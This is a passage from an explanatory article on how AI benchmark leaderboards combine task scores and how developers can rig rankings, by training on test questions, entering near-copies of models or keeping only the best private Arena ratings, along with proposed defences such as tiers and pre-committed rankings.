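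But these figures depend heavily on which models are included. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations, while rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models. Suppose general ability gives scores a standard deviation of 30 points, and independent task-specific strengths have a standard deviation of 10. General ability then explains 900/1,000, or 90%, of the variation on a task. Among leading models whose general ability has a standard deviation of only 5 points, it explains 25/125, or 20%, with the same task-specific strengths. A single ability can therefore explain the gap between old and new models but predict the order of the top ten poorly.

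Principal component analysis may also exaggerate how much the benchmarks have in common. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), it assumes that the benchmarks share all variation and does not account for errors caused by one benchmark's wording or answer format.

Hardt's 2025 book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, defends rankings on other grounds. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page about the book describes how researchers built ImageNot, a data set drawn from noisy web data and designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. They trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, by contrast, don't carry over even between similar data sets. This is a good reason to trust the order of models on one well-made test more than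 their exact scores, but it doesn't show how to combine tests that disagree.

### Sampling error and the winner's curse

Rankings can also change because a score is only an estimate from a limited number of questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks. The paper's February 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard had 173 entries, each pairing a model with the software that runs it. Two entries tied for first with 79.2%.

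Such a leading score is probably too high. The top entry often leads partly because the test happened to suit it, and the more closely matched the entries are, the more luck it takes to beat the rest. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranked all the entries by their scores on those tasks. For each place in the ranking, they measured how far the entry holding it scored above its own result on the full test. They repeated this 5,000 times and scaled the average down, because smaller draws are noisier. By this estimate, the leaders' scores were 0.90 points too high, and correcting for that puts them at 78.3%. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them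 by less than 0.90 points.

Xu and colleagues checked the method on 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The top model's score was 2.38 points too high on average before the correction and 0.73 points off after it. On the full benchmarks, the correction to the top model's score ranged from 0.09 points on a benchmark with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50. Halving this overestimate takes about four times as many tasks.

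The method accounts only for chance in which tasks are on the test, not for differences between repeated runs of the same model or for models that saw the test questions in training.

### How sampling error affects scores and places

Sampling error affects a model's mean score by the same amount no matter how many other models are compared. Suppose a model would correctly answer 70% of all possible questions of some kind, and the test has 100 of them. The standard deviation of its score is about 4.6 points. In a suite of ten equally weighted tasks, scoring 4.6 points too high on this one by chance would raise the model's mean by 0.46 points.

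The same luck changes average rank more when the rivals' scores are closer together. If the scores are five points apart, the model gains at most one place on that task, or 0.1 in average rank. If they are half a point apart, it gains nine places, or 0.9.

SWE-bench Verified is crowded in this way. In the resampled rankings, the two leaders usually finished between first and sixth, but the entries tied for ninth and tenth ranged from fifth to 21st.

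If two models are equally good, adding more questions per task doesn't fix this problem for ordinal rules. As the test gets longer, the gap between their scores shrinks towards zero, and so does its effect on their means. But unless they tie exactly, one still ranks higher, which affects their average ranks as much as a real lead would. Adding more tasks does help, as it does for MTEB's Borda count.

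Pairwise majority has the same weakness. Gordienko and colleagues resampled MMLU questions and recalculated three metrics for small groups of models. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples on average, but the full ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

Ordinal rules are less sensitive to changes that affect all the models alike, such as a harder version of one task, because the ranks don't change as long as the models stay in the same order. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses this reasoning to explain why a small selection of tasks can recover a benchmark's ranking but not its scores. Tasks that about half of the agents pass are the most useful for recovering the ranking.

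### Tiers and partial rankings

Xu and colleagues propose that leaderboards group models into tiers instead of ranking each one individually. For each model, they find the range of ranks that includes its position in at least 80% of the resampled rankings. The first tier starts with the top model and adds models in order as long as all their ranges share at least one rank. The first model whose range doesn't fit starts the next tier.

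The 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified fall into 15 tiers. The leading tier has 13 entries, each of which could plausibly rank sixth. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks have more than one model in the leading tier, and a 50-task test of instruction-following has 19 of its 81 models there.

Tiers get larger when the designer is more cautious. If the ranges cover 95% of the results instead of 80%, the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified grows from 13 entries to 24, and at 99% it has 29. The last model in one tier may also be closer to the first model in the next than to the leader of its own. Models in the same tier aren't necessarily equally good, but the test can't reliably separate them.

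Tiers account for sampling error but not for disagreement about how to weight the tasks. A longer test would measure the gap between a strong programmer and a strong lawyer on each task more precisely, but it would not settle which should rank first.

A partial ranking leaves such pairs unordered. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) used this approach to compare the final performance and speed of three optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network during training. One optimiser ranked above another only if it was better on at least one measure and worse on neither. Otherwise the two were incomparable.

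They did this for eight training problems and then calculated how typical each problem's partial ranking was of the whole set. The least typical ranking came from training an older kind of network on the text of *War and Peace*, where the simplest optimiser beat two refinements of it. The researchers suggest that a benchmark designer might drop that problem to focus on modern networks, or keep it for variety.

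The same idea applies to a suite if the tasks are the measures. In the invented matrix, B and C beat D on all five tasks, so D ranks below both. The other four pairs are incomparable, because each model beats the other on some task. This partial ranking contains only two comparisons, but they hold under any positive task weights, and label noise can overturn them only if it happens to change the order of models on a task.

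A designer can rank more pairs of models by limiting how far the task weights may differ. The ranking by mean score, C, B, A, D, holds for any weights within a factor of three of one another. With a wider spread, A can overtake B if Tasks 1 to 3 count heavily enough. At a factor of about 3.8, B can overtake C. D can pass A only if Task 5 counts more than 24.5 times as much as each of the others.

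## How each rule rewards developers and resists gaming

Task weights, label noise and sampling error can reorder a leaderboard without anyone intending it. Developers also try to raise their models' rankings, and the aggregation rule affects which of their efforts succeed.

### Which improvements raise a model's place

In the invented matrix, model A scores 74, 82, 52, 66 and 70 on the five tasks. Suppose its developer has time for only one of three improvements. The table shows A's results after each one, and the Borda column also shows the total for B, the leader under that rule.

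| Improvement to A | Mean | Median | Borda total (B's total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 70 | 10 (11) |
| 10 points on Task 3 | 70.8 | 70 | 10 (11) |
| 3 points on Task 4 | 69.4 | 70 | 11 (10) |
| 4 points on Task 5 | 69.6 | 74 | 11 (11) |

When models are ranked by mean score, a point is worth the same on every task, so the developer should work on whichever task offers the most points for the effort, which here is Task 3.

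Under the median, only Task 5 helps, because A's middle score is there.

Under the Borda count, and therefore under mean win rate, A's developer gains most by improving on Task 4, where three more points would move A past B. Ten more points on Task 3 would not move A past any model. A developer can target improvements this precisely only if it knows its rivals' scores, and a new model can make the effort worthless.

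Pairwise majority already ranks A first, so none of the improvements matters. Under that rule, a developer gains nothing when its model wins a fourth task against a rival it already beats on three of five.

### Training on the test questions

All three improvements could come from honest work, but a dishonest developer could instead train the model on a benchmark's own questions and answers. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues calculate the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. Training on more tasks costs more and is easier to detect, so a higher number means a leaderboard is harder to rig.

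For the mean, the calculation starts with the gap between the leader's mean and the target model's mean. Multiplying it by the number of tasks, m, gives the total number of points the target has to gain. The developer then picks the tasks where the target has the most room to improve. If G₁ is the largest possible gain on any task, G₂ the next largest and so on, the answer is the smallest k for which

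G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m × (leader's mean − target's mean)

D, the weakest model in the invented matrix, has a mean of 59.4 against C's 75.0, so it needs 5 × 15.6 = 78 more points in total to match C. If training raises a score to 100, D can gain 60 points on Task 3 and 45 on Task 4. One task isn't enough, but those two add 105 points and raise D's mean to 80.4, so k is 2.

The other rules require three tasks:

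- **Median.** C has the highest median, 75, and D needs three scores of at least 75 to match it.
- **Pairwise majority.** D has to beat B and C on three tasks out of five.
- **Mean win rate.** Training on two tasks gives D at most 7 Borda points to B's 9. Training on Tasks 1 to 3 gives it 10 to B's 8.

The same calculation for each model, counting a tie for first as success, gives these numbers.

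| Target model | Mean | Median | Mean win rate | Pairwise majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Which rule is hardest to game depends on the model. Model C ranks first under the mean and the median, model B under mean win rate, and model A under pairwise majority, so each needs no further training to come first under the rules it already leads.

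### Results on two real suites

Gordienko and colleagues ran this calculation on HELM's MMLU results (22 models, 57 subjects) and the Open LLM Leaderboard's BIG-Bench Hard results (4,507 models, 24 tasks), treating each model in turn as the target. The first two columns give the median number of tasks across the targets, and the last two give the share of targets that could reach first place on BIG-Bench Hard with at most five or ten tasks.

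| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | Five tasks or fewer | Ten tasks or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 | 0.98% | 19.30% |
| Median | 23 | 12 | 1.04% | 15.46% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 | 0.33% | 6.17% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 | 0.49% | 3.35% |

Mean win rate is by far the hardest rule for a typical model to game. Suppose a model beats half its rivals on each of the 24 tasks, and the leader has a mean win rate of 0.95. To catch up, the model must raise the sum of its win rates by 24 × 0.45 = 10.8. Training on a task adds only 0.5, by raising its win rate there from 0.5 to 1, so it must train on 22 tasks.

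The mean is easier to game than a win rate because a model can be trained to score far above the leader on one task, and that margin can offset its losses on others. A win rate ignores margins, so a large win counts no more than a narrow one.

Pairwise majority and the median both limit how many tasks a model must do well on to rank first. A model that comes first on at least half the tasks can't lose a pairwise majority to any other model, whatever it scores on the rest. Pairwise majority therefore requires first place on at most 29 tasks in MMLU and 12 in BIG-Bench Hard, and the typical model needs exactly that many.

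The order of the rules changes for models that need five tasks or fewer. On BIG-Bench Hard, 47 models meet this limit under the median, 44 under the mean, 22 under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. Pairwise majority is the hardest rule to rig with so few tasks, though the 95% interval for its percentage (0.12% to 0.60%) overlaps the one for mean win rate (0.23% to 0.81%). On MMLU, one of the 22 models meets the limit under each of these two rules, and it must be the model that already leads.

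Developers of the models closest to the top have the most to gain from cheating. Among the quarter of models with the highest mean scores, the median number of tasks on BIG-Bench Hard was 9 under the mean, 10 under the median, 12 under pairwise majority and 18 under mean win rate. Mean win rate still has the highest median, but its lead is smaller than for the whole table.

### Assumptions that favour the cheat

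The calculation assumes that training raises the model's score to 100% on every chosen task and never lowers it on any other, and that rivals' scores stay the same. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that this is deliberately generous to the developer, since leaked test data may help only partly and may harm other skills.

The mean may be harder to game in practice than the assumption of perfect scores suggests. If training could raise D's scores only to 85, its two largest gains would be 45 and 30 points, for a total of 75, short of the 78 it needs. D would then have to train on three tasks under the mean, as under the other rules.

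Counting tasks also gives a short test the same weight as a long one, though the long one takes more work to train on. When Gordienko and colleagues counted test questions instead, the typical model on MMLU needed 16% of the questions under the mean, 19% under the median, 26% under pairwise majority and 60% under mean win rate.

They also proved that finding the cheapest set of tasks is NP-hard under the Borda count, and under mean win rate if there are no ties, by showing that the problem is the same as one from the study of elections, in which someone pays voters to move a candidate up their ballots. This gives little protection in practice, because a standard solver found exact answers for all 4,507 models, and all the experiments together took about two hours on a laptop.

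### Near-copies that change the pool

Developers can rig a ranking by training on test data. If the ranking uses mean win rate, they can also change it by entering more models, because mean win rate depends on the pool of models compared. The calculation keeps that pool fixed, so it leaves out this effect.

Suppose C's developer enters slightly weaker copies of C, each finishing just behind C on every task. Each copy adds 5 points to C's Borda total, because C beats it on all five tasks. It adds 4 to B's total and 3 to A's, because B and A beat the copy only on the tasks where they beat C.

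| Copies of C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| 1 | 13 | 15 | 13 |
| 3 | 19 | 23 | 23 |
| 4 | 22 | 27 | 28 |

Four copies move C from third place to first, even though its answers haven't improved. But copies of D would never lift D above B or C, because both beat D on every task and so gain as many points from each copy as D does.

The same weakness appeared in HELM's results. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied the scores of 37 models on the 16 core tasks of HELM, which at the time ranked models by mean win rate. They found that removing the low-ranked Cohere Medium from the pool made the top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swap places. They warn that a developer could reach the top by entering many models that each make just one more mistake per task than its own, although they don't expect anyone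 to do so.

Most of the study concerned reliability rather than cheating. Perlitz and colleagues drew new sets of tasks and test questions at random from HELM's own, 1,000 times for each design, and checked how much the ranking changed. Drawing different questions barely changed it, and a tenth of the questions gave nearly the same ranking as all of them. Drawing different tasks changed the ranking a lot. Two neighbouring models at the top had a 22% chance of swapping places, or 14% if HELM counted each data set separately instead of grouping related ones into a single task. All these tests used mean win rate, so they can't show whether a mean score would have been steadier.

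Their criticism of mean win rate therefore doesn't conflict with the rigging study. Cheating on the test is hard under mean win rate, but adding near-copies is easy if the leaderboard accepts them. Organisers who choose the models in a suite can leave near-copies out, but those running an open suite may struggle to do so because related models are often legitimate entries. The 4,507 entries on BIG-Bench Hard came from 718 accounts.

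Adding copies of a model doesn't change the order of the other models under pairwise majority or a mean of fixed scores, so developers can't game either rule this way. But both are much easier than mean win rate to game by training on the test.

### Copies on voting sites

Bradley–Terry ratings are open to the same attack because, like the Borda count, they depend on the pool. *Leaderboard Hacking* tested this on a public set of over 100,000 votes from Arena, covering 55 models. For each model, the researchers found the rival whose copies would help it most and added as many as ten copies, assuming each would have the same wins and losses as the original. The most useful rival to copy is one that usually loses to the target model but beats the models just above it.

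This typically raised models by one to seven places. The largest rise was 15 places, from 19th to fourth. The easiest models to raise were those rated just below a cluster of rivals.

As a defence, *Leaderboard Hacking* proposes giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models, so that a win by the model in place r counts 1/r. This borrows from the Dowdall rule, which Nauru uses in its elections. The weighting cut the largest possible gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

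Voters can also manipulate ratings. A voter who recognises the models can vote for the worse of two rivals to help a third model. Dishonest votes equal to about a tenth of the total raised models by up to 20 places. Even honest votes can distort a rating if someone chooses the prompts. In the same data, Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th after the researchers added copies of its Hungarian comparisons. They didn't try this on the live site, and expect that its main text leaderboard, with over five million votes, would take far more manipulation to shift.

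### Publishing the best of many noisy ratings

Developers can also gain from testing many models and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined this practice on Arena, which let companies test unreleased models anonymously. The researchers asked the site's anonymous models who had made them and counted 27 private models from Meta, tested just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

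The winner's curse applies when a developer tests several equally good models and keeps the highest rating, just as it applies to the top score on SWE-bench Verified. Singh and colleagues prove that the highest of two or more such ratings has a higher expected value than a single rating, unless the ratings contain no error.

The size of the effect depends on the number of votes. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched rivals, a rating has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. For identical models with normally distributed errors, the best rating is too high by these amounts on average:

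| Identical models tested | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 4 points |
| 10 | 10 points |
| 27 | 13 points |
| 50 | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues gave much larger figures from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the detailed text gives about 50 points from 20.

Arena objected that the simulation drew ratings from a distribution whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In Arena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, adds that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with luck. Helping a developer find the better variants is part of a benchmark's job, so only the part of the gain that comes from luck is an error.

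Arena is probably right about the size of the error, but a gain of 11 points is still useful because only 17 points separated first and tenth place on its text leaderboard in October 2025.

Singh and colleagues also tested this on the live site by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the ratings didn't show any real difference. This is true, but a developer who could publish only the higher rating would still have gained four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model were 38 points apart, with nine models between them, but some of that gap may have been real.

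Votes cast after release reduce the error. If the 3,000 test votes remain in the total and 27,000 new ones arrive, an overstatement of 11 points shrinks to about one. The overstatement therefore matters most in the first days after release, when the rating is likely to attract the most attention.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Arena had disclosed its policy. Singh and colleagues called it unstated, but LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had published rules under which it shared an unreleased model's results privately and let the developer withdraw the model. In its reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules weren't clear on that point. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) now says that they may, and it marks the rating of a model tested before release as preliminary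 until it receives enough new votes.

Private testing can also supply training data. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with none, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, the win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Accuracy on MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that an AI judge had marked the ArenaHard answers, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The gain on ArenaHard was large but left the model far from a perfect score. The rigging study assumes a larger effect, though the training here used prompts similar to the test questions rather than the questions themselves.

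### Making developers choose in advance

Banning private tests wouldn't remove the reward for luck, because a developer could still enter several copies of a model publicly. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that copies can help even if voters behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

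They also simulated votes using Arena's ratings from January 1, 2026. Entering one extra copy of a model raised the best rank of some models by seven or more places. The gains were largest on specialised leaderboards, such as coding, which had at most about 30 votes per pair of models. Allowing ties would make small differences in rating matter less, but Hays and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that Arena didn't allow them.

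Their remedy is to make each company rank its own models before the votes come in. If a model then gets a higher rating than one its company ranked above it, the leaderboard lowers its rating to match. Under this rule, if Cohere had ranked first the copy of Aya-Vision-8B that later got 1,069, its best rating would have been 1,069. If it had ranked the other copy first, both would have received 1,052. Since the copies are identical, Cohere could only guess, and its best rating would average 1,060.5, the same as if it had entered one copy.

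The rule doesn't require detecting copies, and it makes ratings more accurate if companies rank their models correctly. But a company may not know which of its models is better, or may have a reason to misreport it. Suppose its best model is closed and its second-best has downloadable weights. The company might rank the open model first so that an unlucky rating for the closed model can't lower the open model's rating on the leaderboard for open models. Hays and colleagues suggest ignoring a company's order once there are enough votes to separate two models, so that a wrong order stops mattering as votes accumulate.
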